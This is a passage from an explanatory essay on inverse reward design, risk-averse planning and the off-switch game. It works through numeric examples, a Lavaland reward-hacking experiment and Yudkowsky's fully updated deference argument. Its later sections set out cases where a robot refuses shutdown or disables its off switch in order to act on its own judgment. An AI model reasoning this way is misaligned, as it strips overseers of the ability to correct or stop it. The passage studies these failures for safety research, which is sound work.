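Z(w) is easy to calculate with two routes. In realistic cases, Alice could have written any of infinitely many proxies, and finding the feature counts for even one of them requires solving a planning problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways around this. One is to draw a limited number of weight vectors at random, plan a route for each, and add up the results as if these were the only proxies Alice could have written. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum. (The printed formula omits an exponential from that term.)

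The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, raised to the power β. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward function from them. The more competent it takes Alice to be, the more demonstrations it counts. In the example with grass, the two methods agree exactly at β = 1, and at β = 0.25 the approximation gives 63% instead of 66%.

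### Planning for the worst case

Outside the training environment, the robot can reach its target in four steps by crossing one lava cell, or in eight steps by taking a detour with no lava. Each step is still worth −1.

| Lava weight | Lava route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the lava route, because the three lava weights average zero and the route's expected reward is therefore −4, compared with −8 for the detour. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the lava route's reward could be as low as −14.

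How far this robot will go to avoid lava depends on the worst weight in its prior, since training gives it no information about lava. With a worst weight of −10, it accepts any detour shorter than 14 steps. With −3 it would cross the lava, and with −1,000 it would walk a thousand steps to avoid a single cell of it. The probability of the worst weight makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

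In practice, the robot considers only a sample of weight vectors from its posterior. This unintentionally makes probability matter again, because the sample is more likely to leave out improbable vectors. A vector with a probability of 1% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100, but only about a 10% chance in a sample of ten. A robot with a small sample may therefore miss the possibility it should worry about.

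Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two versions of worst-case planning. In the first, the robot finds the worst weight vector for a whole route ξ and picks the route that maximises

min over w of w·φ(ξ).

In the second, it finds the worst weight vector separately for each step and picks the route that maximises

the sum over steps t of [min over w of w·φ(s_t)],

where s_t is the cell it occupies at step t.

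The step-by-step version is more conservative. Suppose there is also unfamiliar ice, and the robot thinks that either lava is worth −10 and ice 0, or the reverse. A four-step route crosses one cell of each. Only one of them can be harmful, so the worst case for the whole route is −14. A robot that assumes the worst at each step counts both as harmful and gets −24. It would therefore prefer a 16-step detour that avoids both and is worth −16, while the whole-route planner would reject that detour.

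"Inverse Reward Design" reports that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests, and suggests that this may be because the robot relies on samples. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled vector gives each terrain a bad weight with a probability of one third. In a sample of ten vectors, there is about a 92% chance that every terrain gets a bad weight from at least one vector, but only about a 4% chance that at least one vector gives all five a bad weight. The whole-route planner can account for the possibility that all five are bad only if the sample contains such a vector.

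Planning step by step also gives each cell a fixed value, its worst-case reward. A robot that was certain of a reward function listing those values would behave identically. Reward uncertainty is one way to arrive at this pessimistic function, but once the robot has it, the uncertainty has no further effect on its behavior.

### The choice of a reference point

Adding the same amount to the value of every option should not change which one an agent chooses. It doesn't change the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature count in training by a constant also leaves both the exact posterior and the inverse reinforcement learning approximation unchanged. Such shifts can, however, change the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case.

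"Inverse Reward Design" shows this with two actions. If the robot subtracts the second action's features from both, the second action has zero for every feature and is worth 0 under every weight vector. The robot then picks the first action only if it is better under every weight vector the robot considers. Otherwise it picks the second, whatever that action is. This is perverse when applied to the two routes, because the robot's choice can depend on which route's features it subtracts.

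| What counts as zero | Worst case for lava route | Worst case for detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | −14 | −8 | Detour |
| The detour | −6 | 0 | Detour |
| The lava route | 0 | −14 | Lava route |

The robot's beliefs are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the lava route counts as zero and the detour is scored relative to it. Lava might be worth +10, and avoiding it would then forfeit that reward and waste four steps, so the cautious choice is to drive into the lava.

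A worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point, an outcome that counts as zero under every reward function it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three options. If the reference point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average feature counts from training, the robot tends to do what it would have done in training. Both of these lead to the detour here, assuming there is no lava at the start or in training.

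The last option compares each route with the other routes available under the same weights. The robot subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ from each route's value to control for the total reward on offer. If only these two routes exist, the worst case is about −6 for the lava route and −14 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. This happens because the calculation gives the chance that lava is valuable as much weight as the chance that it is harmful.

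In the tests in *Inverse Reward Design*, the average feature counts from training worked best as the reference point. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route much like one it already knew, and says the best reference point probably depends on the situation. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a human demonstrator's performance instead. The agent then tends to imitate the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward, and can depart from the demonstration where it is confident of doing better.

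A robot can't identify the cautious option just from being uncertain about its objective. Someone has to decide what counts as normal, and the robot stays close to that.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot can move in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often each robot entered lava, comparing one that took the proxy literally with others that used one of the two approximations and planned for the worst case.

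In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the proxy was random. The robot that took the proxy literally would drive through lava if that was the shortest way. The robots that used inverse reward design had no evidence about the lava weight and mostly avoided lava.

Another version tested reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. In training the two sensors always gave matching readings, so Alice could have put her weights on either one's features with the same result. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

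Suppose a target is worth 10, grass is worth −2, and each step subtracts 1. One sensor reads a lava cell as a target and the other reads it as grass, and the genuine target is eight steps further away. If the robot weights both sensors equally, the lava cell is worth (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 on average and the genuine target is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes to the lava. In the worst case, however, the lava cell is worth −2 and the genuine target is still worth 2, so a worst-case planner goes on to the genuine target, which both sensors identify as a target. The robots in the experiment likewise entered the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did.

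These versions are unrealistic because a designer who forgot about lava wouldn't have built a lava feature. In the harder tests, the terrain type was hidden, and the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the experimenters took 1,000 samples of these three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function to predict her reward from the raw observations. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the reward weights to those labels.

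With raw observations, the results resembled those of the simple tests. The robot avoided lava when it used inverse reward design, even though it had no concept of lava. Lava cells differed from the familiar terrains in ways that hadn't mattered in training, so reward functions that penalised those differences were as plausible as the one Alice had written.

All the methods did much worse with the classifier. A classifier that has never seen lava must assign it a label it already knows, and a map with several lava cells has a good chance of containing one that it labels as a target. If it mislabeled 10% of lava cells this way, a map with ten of them would contain at least one false target about 65% of the time. The robot that used inverse reward design also had a harder inference problem, because the labels are not a linear function of the raw observations. Real systems often define rewards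 on the output of a classifier, which can discard the information that would show that an input is unusual.

The main experiment compared literal robots with robots that were both uncertain about the reward and risk-averse. It didn't include a robot that had the same uncertainty but maximised expected reward, though the table of lava weights shows how such a robot would behave with a symmetric prior.

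### The cost of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it steers around lava. Suppose the robot has good reason to think that an unfamiliar terrain has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. The four-step route across it is worth 4 on average and −14 at worst. The worst-case planner still takes the detour, which is worth −8, and gives up 12 on average.

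*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) presents a method for agents that infer a reward function from demonstrations. The method balances expected reward against conditional value at risk, which is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Suppose that fraction is a tenth, and let λ be the weight on expected reward and 1 − λ the weight on conditional value at risk. In the example with the valuable terrain, the short route then scores 4λ − 14(1 − λ), which is better than −8 if λ is above one third. With the original three lava weights, λ would have to be above 0.6. The designer still has to choose λ, which sets how much expected reward the robot should give up for safety. The method performed better overall than both pure worst-case planning and pure expected-reward maximisation.

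Another approach is to limit which reward functions the agent has to consider. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that is safe enough to use as a baseline. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy in the situations the reference policy encounters, and they plan for the worst reward function that fits. They prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least

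r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Both the improvement and g, the new policy's gain in proxy reward, are measured in standard deviations. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in the situations it visits and the actions it takes. If g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.46 when r = 0.9 but −0.2 when r = 0.6, so in the second case a worst-case planner would do better to keep the reference policy. Every reward function in the set gives the reference policy the same average reward, so that policy also serves as the reference point here.

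The formula doesn't limit how bad the worst-case reward can be in situations that the reference policy never encounters, so in theory the agent should never enter them, whether they contain lava or gold. To reduce excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also developed a version in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. In five test environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic, their methods had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and their true rewards remained competitive. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it didn't include.

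Some trained policies still led to situations that the reference policy didn't encounter, because the neural network meant to detect such departures sometimes missed them. Liu and colleagues excluded those trajectories from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. The scores are therefore a better measure of how well the agents handled uncertain rewards in familiar situations than of whether they avoided the lava.

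### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling misspecified objectives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose those questions.

In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it chooses a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, it chooses a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys her one because it is cheaper.

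Inverse reward design doesn't solve this problem, because her final proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available in training, not how she would rank the others. The active version therefore offers her a choice between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but when she chooses the second function, the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

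Comparisons between inferior options can reveal a lot. A perfectly rational designer who names only the best of five possible proxies can give five different answers, but if she compares them in pairs, she can reveal any of 120 rankings.

The assistant picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This favours questions whose answers it can't predict but that Alice would find easy to answer. It can ask her to choose from a short list of reward functions, or to set the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed, perhaps with sliders that show the effect on its behaviour.

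Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-booking task and on a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects that the agent should either approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions in one training environment and was then tested in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even short lists chosen at random led to better performance there than the original method, although long lists were better at first. Choosing the questions for their expected information gain improved the results substantially. The agent could also use questions that involved only simple weighted sums to learn a reward function with hundreds of interactions between features.

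The "human" in these experiments was a simulation that made mistakes of exactly the kind and at exactly the rate the agent expected. The agent maximised the average of the reward functions it still considered possible, rather than planning for the worst case, so it had no special reason to avoid anything unfamiliar.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training. If the training environment has no lava, two reward functions that differ only in their lava weight produce the same behaviour there, so Alice can't choose between them by comparing that behaviour. She would need to compare their behaviour in an environment that contains lava.

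### Finding new environments

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot look for such environments while Alice is still designing the reward function. The robot searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one that would teach it most about her true reward function, and she revises her proxy after seeing how it behaves there.

The designer can write a new proxy that works in every environment so far, or one that needs to work only in the latest. The second option uses an idea from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combined the proxies by inverse reward design. They assume that, given her true reward function, each proxy depends only on its own environment, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods together.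 A proxy that ignores grass because its environment has none doesn't contradict one that penalises grass.

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in new environments than showing the designers random environments or the ones that looked hardest. The most useful environments weren't always crowded. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward function made the car crash.

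They also recruited 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, to design reward functions over four rounds. When the experts used the robot's suggestions, the resulting cars had the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, since real designers' errors don't follow a formula. But the method works only if the simulator can produce the dangerous situation. If none of the environments contain lava, for example, they won't prompt Alice to think about it.

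In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent instead collects environments that it meets after deployment. Once it has a batch, it selects a question, which a human answers separately for each environment. The agent then updates its beliefs and moves on to the next batch. It plans cautiously in the meantime because it may come across lava before anyone has answered a question about it.

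Liampas ran experiments on a 12 × 12 grid and counted Bayesian updates, one for each answer in each environment. With batches of five environments, the agent found the true reward function after 30 updates when it asked five questions per batch, and after 15 when it asked one. With batches of ten environments, it needed only ten updates, all from a single question, though the human had to answer that question once for each environment. The earlier active method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true function in its one environment. However, that comparison used a way of choosing questions that takes less computation than the best one in the original paper.

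In another experiment, Liampas introduced new features with each batch, which the earlier method couldn't handle. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 updates. While it was still very unsure, the rewards under its beliefs varied only about half as much along its cautious routes as along the routes that maximised expected reward.

Liampas compared two kinds of cautious planning, one based on the worst case at each step and the other on the expected reward minus a multiple of its variance. Subtracting the variance once worked best. But variance penalises an action for good surprises as much as for bad ones. If a terrain is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30, its average is 20 and its variance is 100, so it scores −80 and the agent would choose a certain 0 instead. A worst-case planner would recognise that the terrain is worth at least 10. Liampas warns that with a large enough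 penalty on variance, an agent might even choose an action it knows to be harmful over a useful one whose reward is uncertain.

Both kinds of planner often stayed near their starting point and ignored routes that were safe enough and much more rewarding, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". This largely disappeared once the agent had nearly identified the true reward function, but by then the planner that maximised expected reward was also behaving optimally. As in the earlier active method, a program that knew the true reward function gave all the answers.

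Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, question inverse reward design's assumption that the proxy produces nearly optimal behaviour in training, because some proxies fail even there. They also doubt that people can easily supply a prior over reward functions. In their method, a human compares the behaviour of an agent trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy. The agent uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and the process repeats. On a set of reward-hacking tests with simulated preferences, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

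Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method keeps a single corrected reward function instead of a distribution over reward functions. It can therefore repair an error that shows up in the agent's behaviour, but it gives the agent no reason to hesitate when it first encounters lava.

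## One decision under both approaches

The robot in the off-switch game maximises expected value and can consult a human, while the robot in Lavaland plans for the worst case and has no one to consult. We can separate the effect of the human from the effect of the planning rule by giving the same decision to four agents, one for each combination.

The robot must decide whether to bin the papers on the desk. Binning them is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Leaving them is familiar and safe, and is worth 0 either way. If the owner is there, the robot can also propose binning them and let her decide, but she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

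| The robot | Nobody to consult | Owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | Bins the papers (1 beats 0) | Waits for her answer (6.35 beats 1) |
| Plans for the worst case | Leaves the papers (0 beats −20) | Leaves the papers without asking (0 beats −1) |

The worst-case robot calculates the value of asking the owner under each reward function separately. If the papers are rubbish, asking is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the owner needs them, asking is worth 0.05 × −20 = −1, because she occasionally approves binning them by mistake. The robot counts only the lower figure, and since leaving the papers is better than −1, it leaves them without asking. This does no damage, but the owner misses the 6.35 she would gain on average if the robot asked.

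If the owner never errs, asking is worth either 10 or 0, so its worst case is 0, the same as for leaving the papers. A robot that judges actions by their worst case therefore never strictly prefers to ask, however reliable the owner is.

The two planning rules also make the robots sensitive to opposite mistakes by the owner. The expected-value robot bypasses her if she blocks too many good actions. Those mistakes don't affect the worst-case robot, because its worst case is always the one where she needs the papers. Its rating of waiting depends only on the chance that she approves a harmful action, and falls by 0.2 for each percentage point of that chance.

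### What each effect needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the human's preferences and the human's ability to act on them well. Both conditions hold at the desk, but the worst-case robot still doesn't ask. Deference also requires an agent that values learning, which means it counts a better-informed choice as a gain even if that choice may occasionally turn out badly.

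As in the off-switch game, the robot stops deferring to the fallible owner if it is certain what binning the papers is worth, or if she answers by tossing a coin. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that a human can also seem less informative than she is. If two options are incomparable to her but the robot forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will take the reversal as a sign that she is unreliable. The paper proposes allowing her preferences to be incomplete.

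Conservatism also needs uncertainty, but its other requirements are risk aversion and a reference point. Without risk aversion, the robot with nobody to consult bins the papers. The worst-case robot left them only because somebody had chosen leaving them as the reference point, with a value of zero. If binning them were the reference point instead, that robot would bin them.

| Option | Papers are rubbish | Owner needs them | Worst case |
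|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the papers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave them | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| Wait for the owner | −0.5 | 19 | −0.5 |

The worst-case robot now bins the papers without asking. The expected-value robot still waits, because each row has lost the same amount on average.

In these two models, reward uncertainty is therefore necessary for both effects but sufficient for neither. The other conditions they need can also conflict, because the risk aversion that protects the papers when the owner is away also stops the robot from asking her when she is there.

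### Free information and the worst case

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected value. As *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains, an agent that learns first can choose the best option in each case, and the average value of those choices is at least as high as that of the single option with the best average. The proof relies on averaging, so it doesn't carry over to a worst-case planner.

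In the desk example, the worst-case robot's problem is with handing over the decision. If it could hear the owner's answer and still choose for itself, it would leave the papers alone whatever she said, because she errs 5% of the time and so her "go ahead" doesn't rule out a loss of 20. Hearing her answer would neither help nor harm it.

Bradley and Steele give an example in which the information itself makes things worse. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

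Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is one half, however the marbles are divided. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the agent takes it. Once it knows the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, since that urn might contain only black marbles or none. The worst case is now a loss of 1, so the agent refuses the bet and gets 0. Because it can foresee this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn the coin selected.

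The rule in this example, called gamma-maximin, picks the option with the highest expected value under the least favourable probability the agent still considers possible. Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee whose members each believe in a different probability. Every member would welcome the information if they alone were going to place the bet afterwards. But they all know the committee will refuse the bet, because for either urn one member is sure of losing.

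An agent that could commit in advance to betting whichever urn came up wouldn't have this problem. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of information for agents that choose such a plan before they learn anything. These agents can always plan to ignore what they learn, so free information never has a negative value under that definition. Iskandar also proves that perfect information never has a negative value under gamma-maximin, which is consistent with the tie at the desk when the owner never errs.

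Worst-case planning can even make information more valuable. In another of Iskandar's examples, there are two actions, and each is worth 1 in one state of the world and −1 in the other. A worst-case planner rates both at −1, while with perfect information it is sure of getting 1, so the information is worth 2 to it. An agent that maximises expected value never gains more than 1, whatever probabilities it assigns. (The difference disappears if the planner can toss a coin between the actions, which guarantees it an expected value of 0.)

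Suppose the desk robot had to bin one of two stacks of papers, with these payoffs. Asking would raise its worst case from −1 to 0.9, even if the owner erred 5% of the time. The robot in the original example has no such reason to ask, because it can choose an option it already considers safe.

### Neth's two reasons

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that such exceptions undermine the off-switch game's guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the agent maximises expected value, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and has perfect access to what the human wants.

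An agent might not defer because it doesn't value learning. Neth mentions agents with imprecise probabilities, like the one with the urns, and agents that follow risk-weighted expected utility. This theory, associated with the philosopher Lara Buchak, can give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well.

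Suppose a robot of this kind is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish. It rates binning them at −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3. The owner offers her opinion for free, but she is wrong 30% of the time. If she said "stop", the chance that the papers are rubbish would fall to 79%, and the robot would leave them. Listening to her would give a payoff of 10 in 63% of cases, 0 in 34% and −20 in 3%. The robot rates this at −20 + 0.97² × 20 + 0.63² × 10 = 2.8, so it prefers to bin the papers without hearing her opinion.

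The risk-weighted robot refuses to hear from the owner because her "stop" would probably be wrong but would still persuade it. An expected-value robot would listen and then bin the papers even if she said "stop", since binning them would still be worth 3.8. Both robots bin the papers, but only the risk-weighted one has a reason to avoid hearing from the owner.

An agent may also doubt its own ability to learn. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can at best approximate it, and an advanced agent would probably realise that its updating might go wrong. Suppose the desk robot's owner never errs and the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, but it sees a 3% chance that it will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer. Listening is then worth about 9.6, slightly less than the 9.7 from acting at once. Neth notes that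 for any chance of faulty updating, however small, there is some situation where an agent should refuse free information.

His other reason applies even to an agent that values learning. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers the hotel's value to her equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But her answer could be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

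The off-switch paper had already shown that a confident robot stops deferring to an error-prone human. Neth adds that an agent can value information and still not defer, since Good's theorem gives it a reason to listen to the human but not to obey. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring to her is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

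Neth considers several replies. Designers could avoid building agents that are averse to risk or ambiguity, but many people have these attitudes and may want their AI systems to share them. Designers could make the agent assume that people never mislead it, but it would then do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Another reply is that Rob is right not to defer when Alice is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if Rob has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the objective correctly, and he thinks specifying the prior correctly is presumably just as hard.

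He thinks a proof that an AI system will defer needs strong assumptions, which may not hold for real agents, because the weaker assumptions that hold more widely prove little.

The argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but does not establish how often deference would fail. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. But the harm also depends on what the agent does when it doesn't defer, since it defeats the purpose of an off switch only if it goes ahead with a doubtful action. The worst-case robot at the desk leaves the papers alone, while Rob books the hotel and the agent with the urns takes the bet.

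### When a cautious agent asks

The worst-case robot refuses to ask because it gives no weight to expected value. Suppose it instead gives a weight of w to expected value and 1 − w to the worst case, similar to the compromise in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. If the owner errs 5% of the time, asking scores 6.35w − (1 − w), which is better than leaving the papers if w is above about 0.14. If there is nobody to ask, binning the papers scores w − 20(1 − w), which is better than leaving them only if w is above about 0.95. For any w between these two values, the robot asks when it can and leaves the papers when it can't.

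The weight also determines how reliable the owner has to be.

| Weight on expected value | Robot waits if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | never strictly prefers to wait |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 46% |

If the robot gives some weight to the average outcome, it again has an incentive to ask a human whose error rate is known and small. If it plans only for the worst case, any error rate above zero removes that incentive.

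Moderate caution can make a confident robot more deferential. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, and the owner errs 3% of the time. A robot that maximizes expected value bins them without asking her, as Rob does. But if the robot puts half the weight on the worst case, binning the papers scores about −5.2 and waiting scores 4.5, so it asks.

Another way to soften the rule is to limit the probabilities the robot considers. Planning for the worst reward function is the same as using gamma-maximin and allowing every probability from 0 to 1. If the robot can instead assume at least a 10% chance that the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth at least 0.1 × 9.5 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.05, so it asks. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) shows that, for a particular class of imprecise beliefs, more informative experiments remain more valuable even under a worst-case rule.

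Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability the agent considers. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it may allow the agent to do so. At the desk, waiting is worth between −1 and 9.5 and leaving the papers is worth 0, so the rule allows either. An agent that follows the rule may be rational, but a designer who needs to know that it will ask can't rely on the rule to ensure this.

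Iskandar also mentions minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available under the same reward function and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the robot leaves the papers, it could fall short by 10, and if it bins them, by 20. If it waits for the owner who errs 5% of the time, it falls short by at most 1. A robot following this rule therefore asks her when it can and leaves the papers when it can't. Minimax regret also needs no reference point, because adding the same amount to every option under one reward function doesn't change the shortfalls.

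But in the earlier lava example, a robot that minimises its largest regret would drive into the lava, because it could lose more by avoiding valuable lava than by crossing harmful lava.

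## Fully updated deference: what remains once the agent has learned all it can

The robots in the previous examples face one decision and get at most one answer. A robot that works for the same person for years keeps learning about her, and the more it knows, the less it gains by consulting her. A fully updated agent has learned everything about its objective that its prior and the available evidence allow. It may still be uncertain, but it no longer expects any observation to change its beliefs.

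Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an agent that has learned all it can has no reason to defer, and that an agent that expects to reach this state has a reason to resist shutdown long before then. He makes the argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

### A shrinking reason to ask

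Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's incentive to wait falls to zero as it becomes certain, even with a human who never errs. Neth's hotel example shows how quickly this happens. If Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking it immediately is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18, a gain of 8. With the earlier range of −10 to 90, the gain is only 0.5. If further evidence moved the range to −1 to 99, the gain would be 0.005. Each time the chance of harm halves, the gain from asking falls to a quarter.

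If the human makes mistakes, the robot eventually stops waiting for her. Under the Gaussian rule, it waits only while |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. Suppose its belief starts with a variance of 189 and each observation has a noise variance of 189, so that after n observations the variance of its belief is 189/(n + 1). Take β = 5, which describes a fairly reliable human who approves an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth −20 about 2% of the time. If the robot's best estimate stays at 1, it still waits for her after 17 observations but not after 18.

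An owner may be glad that her robot has stopped asking about every piece of paper, but Yudkowsky is concerned about a robot that also stops letting her shut it down.

### Three possible objectives

Yudkowsky's example has three equally likely utility functions but no numbers. To add some, suppose a robot is making a garden for a family that wants vegetables, flowers or a lawn. The right kind of garden is worth 10 if the robot makes it and 6 if the family does, because the robot is the better gardener. The wrong kind is worth 0, and a mixture of all three is worth 4 whichever kind the family wants. The family knows which kind it wants and will make the garden itself if the robot shuts down.

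| Robot's policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess what they want and make it | 3.3 |
| Make a mixture | 4 |
| Shut down and leave the garden to the family | 6 |
| Stay on, find out what they want, then make it | almost 10 |

If the robot had only the first three policies, it would choose to shut down. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI has already started to pursue the first utility function when it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button and concludes that this function is wrong. In the garden example, that leaves two possibilities, so a guess is now worth 5. Shutting down is still the robot's best option unless it can find a compromise between those two that is worth more than 6.

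The general condition is that

Σ pᵢ × Rᵢ(robot's best plan for the average) < Σ pᵢ × Rᵢ(what humans achieve if Rᵢ is true).

Humans can satisfy this condition even if they are much less capable than the robot, because they pursue the right objective while the robot has to hedge. Arbital notes that a wide variety of possible objectives makes this easier. With a thousand kinds of garden instead of three, a guess would be worth only 0.01. But if the only two possible objectives are paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything humans would plausibly do.

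The fourth policy removes the reason to shut down, because the robot can stay on, watch the family, ask them questions and then make the garden they want. It doesn't have to learn perfectly. If it identifies the right garden with probability p, staying on is worth at least 10p, which is better than shutting down if p is above 60%. The number of possible gardens matters only if it makes the right one harder to identify. A more capable robot needs even less information. If it could make a garden worth 100, it would refuse to shut down even if it had to guess blindly among the three, because the guess would be worth about 33 on average.

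The robot resists shutdown for this reason even before it has learned anything, when it is most uncertain. It can't predict whether it will learn that the family wants vegetables or flowers, but it can predict that it will find out, and it has to stay on in either case. Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can foresee any change in its beliefs that humans can foresee, and that a consistent Bayesian agent that foresees such a change acts as if it had already happened. He thinks reasoning at a high human level, or perhaps lower, would be enough for an agent to meet the first assumption.

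### Disabling the switch in order to learn

The desk example shows when a robot would do better to disable its switch and consult other sources of information first. If there is a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish and the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 7 − 13 × 0.1 = 5.7. If the robot could instead disable the switch, spend the evening reading the papers and her letters, and then be wrong only 2% of the time, that would be worth 7 − 13 × 0.02 = 6.74.

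The robot could still ask her afterwards, but her answer would make no difference. If its reading suggests that the papers are rubbish and she says "stop", there is still a 93% chance that they are rubbish (assuming that its mistakes and hers are independent), so it bins them. If its reading suggests that she needs them and she says "go ahead", there is a 70% chance that she needs them, so it leaves them alone.

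If the owner never erred, the robot could not do better than the 7 it gets by waiting, so it would have no reason to disable the switch. The garden robot resists even though the family makes no mistake about its own preferences. Shutdown at the desk prevents only one action, but shutdown in the garden also deprives the family of a better gardener. A long-lived robot will usually be in the garden robot's position, because shutting it down ends all its future work as well as the action that prompted the shutdown.

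### Attempted repairs

Arbital argues that making the robot believe it can't discover the family's wishes by watching them would conflict with the reason for deferring. Shutdown was worth 6 because the family would plant whichever they wanted, vegetables or flowers. A robot that watched them planting could therefore tell which they wanted.

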